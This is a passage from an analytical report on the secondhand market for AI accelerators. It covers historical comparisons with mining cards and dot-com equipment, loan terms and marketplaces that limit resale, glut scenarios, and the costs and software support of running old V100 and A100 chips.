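Prices of the newest generation of cards fell by 6.9% on average, but most of the decline had come earlier. The three RTX cards in the table had already lost 60 to 61% between August 2021 and August 2022, according to *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022). The Merge was widely expected, and some miners sold over the summer to get ahead of other sellers. An expected wave of retired accelerators could likewise lower prices before many of the chips go on sale.

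Used cards explain at most part of the 60%. Mining had become less profitable, the pandemic's chip shortage was easing, and buyers were waiting for Nvidia's next generation. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, found that secondhand prices of the best mining cards tended to rise and fall with the price of Ethereum's currency, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the change came from miners selling cards and how much from weaker demand.

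Sales on eBay were tiny compared with the number of cards in use. Across all the models that Tom's Hardware tracked, about 5,300 cards sold in two weeks. At that pace, selling 20 million cards would take about 145 years. Miners also had other outlets. PC Gamer's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* describes one seller who sold 19 RX 6700 XTs for about $303 each. Still, the comparison shows that sales of a small share of the cards in use can set the market price.

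Many cards never went on sale. By 18 September almost no GPU earned enough from mining to pay for electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge* (2022). But *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) estimates that at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was still running after the Merge. Some miners were betting that coin prices would recover, some used the heat at home, and some believed in the cause. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, which kept them out of the secondhand market.

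Gamers were the obvious buyers for the rest, but they heard conflicting reports about quality. Rock Paper Shotgun cited tests by the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips in which former mining cards were at worst negligibly slower than new ones. Kotaku Australia reported that buyers had found many former mining cards defective. Neither gave a failure rate. Rock Paper Shotgun also noticed that former mining cards cost only slightly less than other used cards. Buyers may not have been worried, or they may have been unable to tell which cards had been used for mining, in which case the miners' cards would have lowered the price of other used cards too.

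### Fibre and routers after the dot-com crash

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre across continents and under oceans. They built far more than their customers needed, and several went bankrupt, including Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom that July. The networks then sold for a fraction of their original cost. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing in December 2003. In November 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to buy an undersea network from Tyco for $130 million, about 4% of the roughly $3 billion it had cost to build.

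Other telecoms companies benefited directly, two to four years after the crash began. Ordinary people benefited later and indirectly, through cheaper connections and the internet services that came to depend on them.

Unused fibre could remain usable until customers needed it, because undersea cables have a design life of about 25 years and unused fibre needs no electricity. Engineers can also multiply a fibre's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends, so a cable from 2001 could become more useful as optical technology improved. An H100 can benefit from better software, but its arithmetic speed will never exceed what Nvidia built into it in 2022, so one stored for five years will fall five years further behind newer chips.

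Routers and other network equipment aged much faster than the cables. Cisco, the leading maker, wrote off about $2.2 billion of unsold inventory in 2001, when its new equipment was competing with nearly new equipment from failed start-ups. Small companies and people studying for networking qualifications could buy professional equipment cheaply, because it fitted standard racks and worked with ordinary cables.

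Accelerators are more like the routers than the fibre. The building and its connection to the power grid are the closest thing to fibre in an AI data centre, and they can serve several generations of chips.

### How far the comparisons apply

| Equipment | Durability | Running cost | Standard format | Possible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | 6.5 years in service on average | High, including trained staff | Within IBM's range | Large organisations |
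| PCs | Nearly worthless after 5–6 years | Low | Yes | Almost anyone |
| Cloud servers | Several years | Moderate | Parts often, whole machines less so | Businesses and parts dealers |
| Mining cards | Several years | High for miners, low for gamers | Yes | Millions of PC owners |
| Routers | Several years | Moderate | Yes | Businesses and students |
| Fibre | Decades | Almost none while unused | Yes, but fixed in place | Telecoms and internet companies |
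| SXM accelerators | Six years or more in several fleets | High | Only with a matching server | Mostly data centres and laboratories |

Accelerators are similar to other electronics in durability. Most mainframes and PCs still worked when their owners gave them up, and *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002) argues that official statistics on America's stock of computers were wrong because they ignored this. The same pattern would leave plenty of working accelerators to sell, provided that the newest, hottest-running chips last as well as older ones.

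Sales of used mining cards are a misleading guide to the market for used accelerators, especially on running costs. Miners paid for electricity 24 hours a day, while a gamer who uses a 320-watt card for two hours pays about six cents per evening at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity costs therefore mattered much less to the gamers who bought the cards than to the miners who sold them. A used accelerator is more likely to go to another data centre, which has to weigh the same running costs as the seller.

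The format of SXM modules also narrows their market, because they will be much harder to use if data centres scrap the special servers built for them.

The most important difference between the markets for used mining cards and used AI accelerators is the number of possible buyers. Gamers still wanted graphics cards when cryptocurrency mining became unprofitable. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, most potential buyers of accelerators would lose interest at the same time as the sellers. Prices might then fall further than they did for mining cards, but mostly because few people would have a use for the chips.

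*DumpsterCluster* points out that the low price of V100s reflects weak demand as well as abundant supply. If its results led many organisations to buy old GPUs to run language models, prices would probably rise.

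## Which retired accelerators reach the open market, and what could cause a glut

Owners may sell the chips they remove from their racks, but they may also move them to another site, keep them for spares or shred them. Many more chips stay in the racks because their owners are still running them or have promised a lender not to sell them.

### From the rack to the next owner

Owners usually try to reuse old accelerators themselves before selling them. They can switch a server from training to inference without moving it, and keep a few retired chips as spares for a fleet still running. Spares become valuable once the manufacturer stops making the chip, as Oak Ridge found when it had to replace thousands of Titan's GPUs.

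Owners send equipment they can't use to a broker or an asset-disposition firm. An April 2026 report by SiliconX, a start-up that grades used hardware, describes the steps for a batch of 24 H100s, though the batch may be a demonstration rather than a real consignment. The firm erased the three servers' disks, recorded who had held the equipment at each stage and marked all 24 chips for export screening. Two chips failed a reliability test and went for recycling, with materials worth about $340. A working H100 sold for a median of $27,400 that month, based on five comparable sales, so an owner who scraps one loses nearly all its value.

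Brokers sell in very different quantities. Exit Technologies' *Buy Used A100 80G For less*, for example, offers single cards, eight-card servers and pallets of servers. Individuals trade with each other on the ServeTheHome forums and Reddit, though IntuitionLabs warns that these sales are the least representative guide to prices.

Some retired servers reach the market as separate parts. TechRadar's *Mysterious 88-core AMD CPU surfaces on eBay* reports the listing of a processor that apparently never went through normal retail channels, and links it to decommissioned hyperscale hardware. So custom parts from large data centres do reach the open market, at least in small numbers.

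Owners can protect customers' data without shredding accelerators, but those who shred whole servers to avoid removing the disks destroy the accelerators too. Owners may also prefer not to supply competitors with cheap chips. Hyperscalers don't publish how many accelerators they sell or destroy, so any estimate of the share that reaches the market is partly a guess.

### What keeps chips off the market

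The main obstacle to resale is that old chips still earn money where they are. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that a hall with power, cooling and a network is scarcer than the chips inside it. So when a customer's contract ends, the owner tends to rent out the same rack again, as CoreWeave has done with its A100s.

This argument is weaker when new chips are plentiful and would earn much more in the same hall. Even then, the owner may have spare power for the old chips in another hall.

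Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium respectively. They run these mostly in their own data centres, rent them to customers by the hour, and rarely if ever sell used ones. A buyer would also need the boards, network and software that the two companies built around the chips. Both are among the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so keeping these chips off the market removes a good part of the potential supply.

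Nvidia's chips are easier to reuse, but the machines around them are becoming harder to move. An SXM module needs a matching server, which typically holds eight modules, and some servers need a particular kind of rack. Core 4 Solutions, the company behind the supercomputer on eBay, has also advertised a cluster of 240 liquid-cooled 80 GB A100s. Few ordinary server rooms could house it, because it fills three 48-volt Open Compute racks and comes with a fourth rack that distributes the coolant.

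The newest systems are even harder to resell. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, and ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) puts the price of a modern Nvidia rack at up to $7.8 million. A dealer can split up an A100 server and sell the modules to people who own similar servers, but splitting up an NVL72 would destroy the fast links that make it worth having. A used one will therefore probably be sold whole to another data centre.

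### Loans that forbid a sale

Neoclouds buy many of their chips with borrowed money and pledge the chips to the lender. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on 15 May, a separate company that CoreWeave created can borrow up to $3.1 billion. That company owns the servers and collects what customers pay, and CoreWeave can take cash out only while the borrower meets certain conditions. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for dollar loans.

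Each month the borrower must pass a test called the debt service coverage ratio:

(cash left after running costs) / (interest and principal due) ≥ 1.35.

A borrower that only just passes could lose 26% of its cash flow and still make its payments, since 1 / 1.35 is 0.74.

The agreement lets the borrower dispose of surplus, obsolete or worn-out property in the ordinary course of business, but this doesn't cover GPU servers, which the borrower can sell only if the agreement specifically permits it. The lenders receive the racks' serial numbers within 60 days of each borrowing. These restrictions last until the borrower has repaid everything. Repaying early to free the chips costs an extra 2% in the second year and 1% in the third, with a different and possibly larger charge in the first.

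Cape Fear Advisors found the same exception for GPU servers in loans to two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale. CoreWeave alone had $18.8 billion of debt secured on GPUs, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). That would buy about 330,000 B200s at $450,000 for a server with eight.

The lenders care much more about contracts than about resale. An earlier CoreWeave loan depends on a contract with OpenAI, and CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) requires the money billed or received, topped up by the owners if necessary, to be at least 85% of the projected amount, regardless of the price of used GPUs.

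In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion on looser terms than its earlier loans of this type, which relied on customer contracts that lasted as long as the debt. The new loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). If CoreWeave repaid the principal in equal instalments, about $1 billion would still be outstanding when the average contract ended. Whether CoreWeave then renews the contracts or rents the chips to someone else, the last two years of payments depend on what customers will pay for three-year-old chips.

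This makes the loan riskier but doesn't make the chips easier to buy, because the lenders control them for five years, whatever happens to the first customers.

### The marketplaces of 2026

Several companies opened or expanded marketplaces for accelerators in 2026. Compute Exchange, which started trading used GPUs on 17 July, finds suppliers for buyers' requests, then helps with shipping and payment, SiliconANGLE reports. Stoa collects firm quotes from dealers it has vetted, labels hardware as new, refurbished or used, and holds the buyer's payment until delivery. It hopes to attract liquidators and lenders, among others. Nodestream vets the buyer and seller in each deal and offers A100s and H100s alongside Blackwell systems, according to a company press release carried by Fortune (2026).

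Vetting and delayed payment address the risk of lemons that Akerlof described, and should also make prices easier to compare. But a marketplace can't create supply, and much of what these firms offer is new. Edgevana's *Live Inventory* (2026), a broker's stock list dated 26 May, listed 158,272 GPUs, of which 146,160 were GB300s in 72-GPU racks. All the racks with a stated condition were new. Brokers sometimes advertise equipment they don't own, and several may advertise the same lot, so the list is better evidence of what sellers want to trade than of how much stock exists.

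### The supercomputer on eBay

The most visible batch of retired accelerators so far is the 9,600 A100s, in the 40 GB SXM version, that Core 4 Solutions listed for $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per GPU. They come in 300 racks, each with four eight-GPU servers and three management machines.

ServerNews estimated that the main parts were worth about $28.1 million: $24 million for the GPUs, $3 million for the processors and $1.1 million for the memory. That is $2,500 per GPU, not far above the $1,900 that Cao and colleagues recorded on eBay in March. The remaining $31.6 million of the asking price would have to cover racks, cooling, power supplies and network cards. ServerNews thought the total was reasonable, but a dealer who planned to break the machine up would surely offer much less.

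The listing ended on 28 October, and it is not known whether the system sold or the listing expired, according to PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet*. The $6,200 is therefore only one seller's asking price.

The American government's Cheyenne supercomputer sold at auction for $480,085 in 2024. Tom's Hardware estimated that this was about 2% of its original cost, which it conservatively guessed was $25 million. The buyer had to remove 30 racks without help. Cheyenne used ordinary processors, so its price is a poor guide to the value of A100s, but the sale shows how little a large old machine can fetch when the buyer must also find somewhere to put it.

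### How many chips could come up for sale

The number of used chips on sale in a year, from those shipped in one earlier year, is

Q = N · r · w · s.

N is the number shipped, r is the share of them that owners retire during the year, w is the share of retired chips that work, and s is the share of those that owners sell on the open market. Adding up Q for every past year of shipments gives the total supply.

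Suppose makers shipped 3 million accelerators in 2023 and owners retire a quarter of them in a single year. If 90% of the retired chips still work and owners sell half of the working ones, 337,500 chips reach the open market. All four inputs are assumptions, and each row of the table changes one or more of them.

| Change | Used chips for sale that year |
|---|---|
| None | 337,500 |
| Owners retire 10% instead of 25% | 135,000 |
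| Only 60% of retired chips work | 225,000 |
| The five largest owners sell none, others sell half | 98,000 |
| Owners retire 50% and sell 90% of the working chips | 1,215,000 |
| Makers shipped 16.3 million instead of 3 million | 1,834,000 |

The fourth row assumes that the five largest owners held 71% of the chips shipped in 2023, the same as their share of computing capacity at the end of 2025. What those owners decide to do with their chips is a bigger uncertainty than how many chips fail.

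The 16.3 million in the last row is JPMorgan's estimate of AI chip shipments in 2026, and 337,500 used chips are about 2% of that. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025. The used chips would add about 2% to that capacity if they were all H100s, but only 0.7% if they were all A100s, because an A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100.

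Even a supply that is tiny by the industry's standards could be very large for buyers outside it, such as universities and hobbyists. Cao and colleagues needed only 128 GPUs for their cluster, so 337,500 would be enough for more than 2,600 clusters of that size. Universities and hobbyists would be bidding against neoclouds for the same chips, so whether they could get them depends on how many the neoclouds want.

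### Orderly replacement

The gentlest way to get a large supply is for owners to keep replacing chips on schedule. If every chip retires at age L, and shipments grow at a steady rate g per year, then

(used chips for sale) / (new chips shipped) = w · s / (1 + g)ᴸ.

JPMorgan expects shipments to reach 23.3 million in 2027, a rise of 43%. If shipments kept growing at that rate and chips were retired after five years, used chips would amount to 7.5% of new ones, with w and s unchanged. With the three-year cycle that Cao and colleagues expect, they would amount to 15%. Both shares would be lower if measured by arithmetic speed instead of number of chips.

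Millions of chips could therefore come to market in each cycle, as Cao and colleagues predict, without causing a glut. Retiring 16.3 million chips after three years would put about 7.3 million on sale, when the industry was buying several times as many new ones.

If shipments stopped growing and stayed constant, used chips would come to 45% of new ones. If shipments fell by 20% a year for five years, used chips would outnumber new ones by more than a third. Replacing old chips therefore threatens prices only after something else has slowed the industry. Even then, owners can keep their old chips longer, which the formula doesn't account for.

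### A fall in demand

Demand could fall because AI companies run short of money, because customers find AI less useful than they hoped, or because better software needs fewer chips. Huxiu's *AI“循环融资”越来越仰赖一件事* (2026) reports that the technology analyst Ben Bajarin raises the last possibility. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) says a vastly more efficient AI model or a sudden increase in the supply of rare metals could also turn scarcity into surplus. But greater efficiency could also raise demand if cheaper output attracted enough new uses.

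In a glut, the first surplus chips would probably be rented or new ones. A start-up that has rented too many servers can offer them to others within days, and brokers were already describing this by December 2026. If buyers cancel orders, new chips compete with used ones, as mining cards did in 2018.

It is unclear how much new hardware is unused, because there is no figure for how long chips wait between delivery and first use. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Nvidia's inventory is only about a third of one quarter's worth and that the hardware is with the buyers, "somewhere between a loading dock and a running cluster". If buyers had, say, $10 billion of B200s waiting to be installed, at the release price of $44,250 that would be about 226,000 chips, or two-thirds of the used supply in the example.

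By late November, investors were worried enough about a chip glut that The Information put it in the title of *AI Stocks’ Big Worry*. The Information also described unsold servers in the same weeks, though rental prices were still well above those of a year earlier.

A slump might not bring many used chips to market, because a data centre with empty racks doesn't need to retire old machines to make room for new ones. Owners would cut rents first, so renters would benefit sooner than buyers.

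### Nvidia's $500 billion programme

The third possible cause of a glut is a wave of defaults on loans secured by chips. Nvidia is trying to make such loans much more common. On 10 August 2026 it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Gillespie (2026) reports that the deals would use computing hardware as collateral for new debt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had approached only those six firms and none had refused.

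The $500 billion is a target for the total that the partners' platforms might raise over time, according to Nvidia (2026), which had signed memorandums of understanding but not yet final agreements. Each partner will decide which projects to finance. According to Huxiu, the plan is to sell bonds to investors that want to lend for long periods, such as pension funds and insurers.

Long loans are hard to secure against assets that may lose value quickly. Huxiu reports that many lenders have demanded full repayment within three to five years because they assume the chips will be worth little afterwards. Jack Ablin of the investment firm Cresset, which owns Nvidia shares, said the chips have historically had a very short shelf life.

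Nvidia responds by guaranteeing part of the chips' residual value, which is what they can be sold for at a given age. It may do this for up to 25% of a project, case by case. For example, if Nvidia guarantees that the chips in a $1 billion project will still be worth $250 million at the end of the loan, and they turn out to be worth $100 million, it pays the missing $150 million. The lenders lose money on the chips only if they were counting on more than the guaranteed amount. Across the $500 billion, the guarantees could reach $125 billion.

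Nvidia supports its case by pointing to the A100, which is still in commercial use six years after its release, and to the rise in H100 rental prices. It also argues that its chips are easy to move between customers. Computing time is easy to reassign to another customer, but a 72-GPU rack is much harder to transfer.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. A glut would reduce Nvidia's sales of new chips just as it had to pay out for old ones, so lenders would need the money when Nvidia was least able to pay. Nvidia's new chips also make its old ones obsolete, so a very successful new generation would increase its guarantee payouts as well as its sales.

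The programme pays for more chips now, which means more to retire later. But it would also give Nvidia a new reason to keep used prices high, and Nvidia might buy back chips or release them slowly to protect itself. Nvidia has announced no such plan, so this is speculation.

Leasing could matter more. McNulty reports that a separate company planned to raise $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion in debt to buy the GPUs for xAI's second Colossus cluster and lease them to xAI for five years. When such a lease ends, the chips belong to financiers who have no data centre of their own. They may well renew the lease or sell to the tenant, but they have less reason than Google to keep old chips.

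### Credit in the autumn of 2026

Lenders were becoming more cautious by then. The August loan to CoreWeave carried a larger margin over the benchmark rate than the company had paid before or first sought, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave stressed that investors had offered considerably more money than it needed. That is compatible with lenders being more cautious, because a higher interest rate attracts more of them.

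The word "wider" could refer to either comparison, and the size of the difference is unclear, so this loan alone is weak evidence of strain.

The signs were clearer in October. The neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market for riskier bonds to reopen, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A company that pays for long-lived equipment with a one-year loan must find a new lender within the year. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many young cloud companies the market could support. Nvidia's commitments to them had passed $170 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

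Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had almost entirely stopped lending to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Feeley (2026) quotes the remark in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* and agrees with it. Musk has a commercial interest in the matter, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds to rent out GPUs and had just borrowed $40 billion to buy more.

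Feeley argues that GPUs lose value faster than their owners repay the loans on them. The evidence is the 57% fall in SemiAnalysis' H100 composite between late 2023 and October 2025. But one-year H100 rents started rising that month, so a borrower with chips to rent in 2026 was in a better position than the fall implies. The danger would return if rents fell again while credit stayed expensive.

### What lenders would do with a seized cluster

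If CoreWeave's borrowing company defaults on the May loan, the lenders can demand immediate repayment and enforce their claim on the servers. The lenders could then sell the chips, but they have good reasons to keep them running.

At November's median posted rent of $1.94 an hour per chip, with customers for 80% of the hours, the eBay supercomputer's 9,600 A100s would bring in about $130 million a year before running costs. The seller was asking less than half of that for the whole machine. A large customer would negotiate a lower rent, but even at half the posted rate, rental income would match the asking price in about 11 months. The cluster could earn this only in a working data centre, which a seized cluster already has.

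Lenders prepare for this. Under the May agreement, CoreWeave's borrowing company must seek letters from its data-centre landlords that give the lenders "step-in rights", which would let them take the tenant's place. McNulty reports that the lenders behind a $5 billion xAI financing in 2025 have an explicit right to take over the company's 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money.

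McNulty doubts that lenders would enjoy taking over a GPU cluster. A large cluster has faults every day, and the staff who hold much of the knowledge of how to deal with them may leave when the owner fails. A lender who seizes an aircraft can rely on standard maintenance logs, certified appraisers and pilots who will fly it to a new owner, but nothing comparable exists for GPU clusters. A seized cluster is therefore hard to value. Loose chips would be worth even less, so the lenders would more likely hire another operator or sell the whole site than dismantle the cluster.

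Feeley expects the buyers to be financially strong companies that own power, and thinks most of the value they pay for will be in the electricity connection. They might then remove the old GPUs to make room for new ones. Chips could also reach the market if a borrower failed before installing them, or if it lost its lease and the lenders had no right to take it over. Defaults are therefore the most likely way for a large batch to go on sale suddenly, though most of the chips involved would probably stay in data centres.

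### Where a price fall would stop

Cape Fear Advisors points out that an owner who can't sell the servers or use the hall for anything else will accept any rent that covers the avoidable cost. For the H100 in the earlier worked example, that cost is $0.63 an hour. Silicon Data's index stood at about $3.11 in late November 2026, so rents could fall by about 80% before it made sense to switch such a chip off.

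Less efficient chips would reach their floor sooner. Each chip an owner switches off reduces supply and slows the fall in rents for the others. Low rents would also attract people with work that isn't worth doing at today's prices.

Debt does not raise this floor, because switching off a chip does not repay the loan. But bankruptcy can make low rents sustainable for longer. An owner who paid $33,000 for the H100 needs about $1.57 an hour to recover that over five years, ignoring interest, while someone who buys it from a bankrupt neocloud for $5,000 needs only $0.77.

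Sale prices can fall much further than rents. If buyers expect rents to cover only running costs, a chip is worth only its parts and materials, plus something for the chance that rents recover. The two H100s that SiliconX sent for recycling each contained about $170 of materials.

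## What it costs to run retired accelerators

A used 16 GB V100 cost about $60 in March 2026. Running it at its rated 300 watts all year, plus a fifth for cooling and other overheads, takes about 3,150 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which costs $158 at $0.05 per kWh and $473 at $0.15. The chip therefore provides cheap computing only if it does enough work to justify the cost of its electricity and everything else it needs.

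### Beyond the chip

An SXM module needs processors, memory, power supplies and fans, as well as its matching server board. Running a model across several servers also requires network cards, cables and a switch. Buyers can find most of these parts secondhand.

Power and cooling are hard to improvise. Eight V100s can draw 2.4 kilowatts, not counting the rest of their server, while an ordinary American household circuit supplies about 1.8. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. A hobbyist can run one or two of these chips at home, but a hundred need something like a small data centre.

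Someone also has to test the chips, swap broken parts and keep the software working, usually without help from the manufacturer.

Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus all the costs of running the equipment over its period of use. Dividing it by output gives the cost per million tokens:

C = [K + T · (8,760 · W · PUE · p + M)] / N.

K is the price of the whole system, less any resale value, and T is the number of years it is used. W is the average power in kilowatts, PUE is the multiplier for cooling and other overheads, and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour. M is the yearly cost of labour, repairs and space. N is the output over the whole period, in millions of tokens. Old chips have a low K but also a low N, so all the other costs are spread over fewer tokens.

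### Software that no longer supports the V100

Running a model on an Nvidia GPU takes several layers of software. The driver lets the computer control the chip, and Nvidia's CUDA toolkit turns code into programs for it. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, runs on top of these, as do serving engines such as vLLM, which group users' requests into batches.

The current versions of most of these layers no longer support the V100. CUDA 13.0 can't build programs for it, according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. Owners can stay on CUDA 12.9 and the 580 driver series, which NVIDIA plans to maintain until mid-2028. NVIDIA (2026) released an update in that series on 15 June.

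PyTorch also withdrew its ready-made builds for the V100 in stages. Nvidia had dropped the chip from newer versions of cuDNN, a library for neural networks, and PyTorch's developers could not update to those versions while they still supported it. They therefore removed V100 support from some builds of version 2.11, as PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced that version 2.14 would be the last with any ready-made build for the V100, and version 2.15 came out on 28 October (PyTorch, 2026). V100 owners can still compile new versions themselves, and the developers keep one test build to catch anything that breaks.

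*GPU*, vLLM's guide to version 0.18.1, includes the V100 in its requirements, but vLLM now requires a T4 or newer. In *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a user describes failing to install version 0.20 on a V100 server. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of vLLM, also starts its list of Nvidia chips at the T4. Enthusiasts have adapted vLLM to the V100 in a version called *1Cat vLLM*.

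A V100 can keep running the software it runs today. But when a new model needs a newer version of vLLM, the owner has to adapt the code or do without the model. The A100 still has full support. PyTorch offered ready-made builds for the V100 until nine years after the chip's launch. If it does the same for the A100, those builds will be available until about 2029.

Old chips also lack newer number formats. The V100 calculates in FP16, a 16-bit format that can't represent numbers above 65,504. The A100 added BF16, which covers a far wider range with less precision, and many developers now publish their models in it. Converting these models to FP16 usually works, though very large intermediate results can cause errors. Neither chip supports the H100's 8-bit floating-point arithmetic or the B200's 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

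An owner can store a model's numbers in 4 bits each on an old chip and expand them to 16 bits before calculating. This saves memory and bandwidth but does not speed up the arithmetic. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, recommends the H100 for 8-bit models because its software is mature, and the B200 for 4-bit ones. Developers keep improving software support for these formats. Version 2.15 of PyTorch, for example, made 4-bit decoding faster on Blackwell chips such as the B200. The speed gap between a V100 and a B200 can therefore widen years after Nvidia designed both.

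### How the DumpsterCluster works

Cao and colleagues put their 128 V100s into 16 servers, each with two boards of four GPUs. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100.

By March 2026 the same cluster would have cost about $22,000. The price of the GPUs had fallen from around $25,600 to $7,680, so the price of everything else must have risen from roughly $6,000 to $14,000. The jump in memory prices probably explains part of that rise, since the servers hold 4 terabytes of ordinary memory in total.

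Most serving software splits every layer of a model across the GPUs in a server, a method called tensor parallelism. The GPUs must then combine their results for each layer, which requires fast links. Cao and colleagues mainly used pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU holds one or more whole layers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, so 16 V100s can hold five each. A GPU runs its layers, passes the result to the next GPU and starts on another batch of requests. The traffic between GPUs is only 3.125 GB per second, about 1% of what a V100's links can carry.

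In a simple pipeline, GPUs stop calculating while they send and receive data. The team wrote its own serving engine that uses the servers' ordinary processors to move the data while the GPUs keep calculating.

A pipeline increases total output but does not make one user's answer arrive faster, because each new token has to pass through all the layers in turn. V100s need at least 0.16 seconds to read the 70B model's 140 GB of weights one slice after another, so a single user gets at most about six tokens per second, however many V100s the cluster has. Eight H100s that split every layer can read their shares at the same time, which raises the limit to about 190 tokens per second. Cao and colleagues report total output but not waiting times, so their results are most relevant to batch work.

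### Throughput and cost

In the main test, each request had a prompt of about 1,260 tokens and an answer of up to 128. The table gives costs per million tokens, assuming three years of nonstop use and electricity from the Chinese grid. The 8B costs for the newer chips are recalculated from the study's prices and power figures, because the published costs are all rounded to $0.01.

| Chips | 8B: tokens per second | 8B: cost | 70B: tokens per second | 70B: cost |
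|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 V100s | 223,936 | $0.0008 | 1,512 | $0.12 |
| A100 80 GB (one for 8B, eight for 70B) | 12,451 | $0.005 | 8,642 | $0.06 |
| H100 (one or eight) | 29,343 | $0.007 | 19,885 | $0.08 |
| B200 (one or eight) | 62,651 | $0.013 | 37,045 | $0.17 |

On the small model, a V100 produces about a seventh as many tokens as an A100 but costs about a hundredth as much to buy, so each token is much cheaper. On the large model it produces only about a ninetieth as many, which nearly cancels its price advantage, and its electricity alone costs more per token than a used A100's purchase price and electricity together. Used A100s also have a lower cost per token than the H100s and B200s on this model, because they cost much less to buy and their electricity is still a small part of the total.

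The ranking changes with the kind of request. With short prompts and answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the V100s were cheapest on the 70B model, at $0.07 against $0.10 for the A100s, $0.16 for the H100s and $0.26 for the B200s. On the 8B model, the V100s cost about twice as much as the A100s. At the American electricity price of $0.12 per kWh, the A100s were cheapest on the 70B model too.

The V100s' main 70B result looks suspiciously low. Every other chip handled more tokens per second with long prompts than with long answers, as expected if the count includes prompt tokens. Only the V100s on the 70B model were slower with long prompts, at 1,512 tokens per second compared with 2,536 with long answers. Their 8B result almost certainly includes prompt tokens. If it included only answer tokens, each V100 would need to do about 300 TFLOP/s, more than twice its maximum, unless the engine reused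 work on repeated parts of prompts. The 70B result may include only answer tokens, or the engine may have handled this workload badly. If the 70B result does leave out prompt tokens, the V100s' loss on the large model is exaggerated.

The 128-GPU results also appear to come from multiplying smaller tests. In all six combinations of model and workload, the 128-GPU figure is exactly 32 times the result for 4 V100s or 8 times the result for 16. Throughput could grow in proportion to the number of GPUs if they ran many separate copies of a model. But Cao and colleagues also write that going from 4 to 128 V100s raised the 8B model's throughput about 7.6-fold, which would give 53,000 tokens per second, fewer than one B200 produces.

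The tests also used different versions of vLLM. The team tested the A100 and H100 on version 0.6 when it finished building the cluster, and the B200 later on version 0.17. Newer software might make used A100s look even better.

### Counting the whole system and its full power

The study's cost tables include only the $7,680 price of the V100 GPUs, although the working cluster costs $22,000. The A100 and H100 prices also leave out servers, while the B200 price includes one. These omissions favour all the used chips over the B200, and they favour the V100s most, because the rest of the V100 system costs nearly twice as much as its GPUs.

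Power makes a bigger difference. The appendix gives a PUE of 1.2 but no wattage for any chip, though we can estimate wattage from the carbon results. At 584 grams of CO₂ per kWh, the V100s' 985 grams of operating emissions per million tokens on the 70B model imply 1.69 kWh. That is about 60 watts per V100, only a fifth of its rating, even though the figure is meant to include each GPU's share of the server's power. The same calculation gives roughly 330 watts for an A100, 415 for an H100 and 580 for a B200, or 58 to 83% of their ratings.

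At the full 300 watts each, 128 V100s draw 38.4 kilowatts. They take 661 seconds to process a million tokens on the 70B model and use 7.1 kWh, or 8.5 kWh with the overheads. The next table shows the three-year costs of the main 70B test, recalculated on different assumptions.

| Chips | Purchase price includes | Watts per GPU | Cost at $0.05 per kWh | Cost at $0.15 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
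| 128 V100s | GPUs only | 60 | $0.14 | $0.31 |
| 128 V100s | Whole cluster | 60 | $0.24 | $0.41 |
| 128 V100s | Whole cluster | 300 | $0.58 | $1.42 |
| 8 A100s | GPUs only | 400 | $0.06 | $0.08 |
| 8 H100s | GPUs only | 700 | $0.08 | $0.09 |
| 8 B200s | Whole server | 1,000 | $0.17 | $0.18 |

The A100s would still be cheaper per token than the V100s if the price of a server were included. Even at $82,000, the top price for an A100 server on China's black market, they would cost $0.11 per million tokens with cheap electricity, assuming the server holds the usual eight chips.

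Each V100 probably draws between 60 and 300 watts. The study uses the same wattage for every workload, although the V100s ran at about 22% of their maximum arithmetic rate in the main 8B test and only about 1% in the 70B test. A chip that spends most of its time waiting should draw much less than its rated power, so 300 watts is an upper limit for the 70B model. Finding the actual figure would require metering the cluster.

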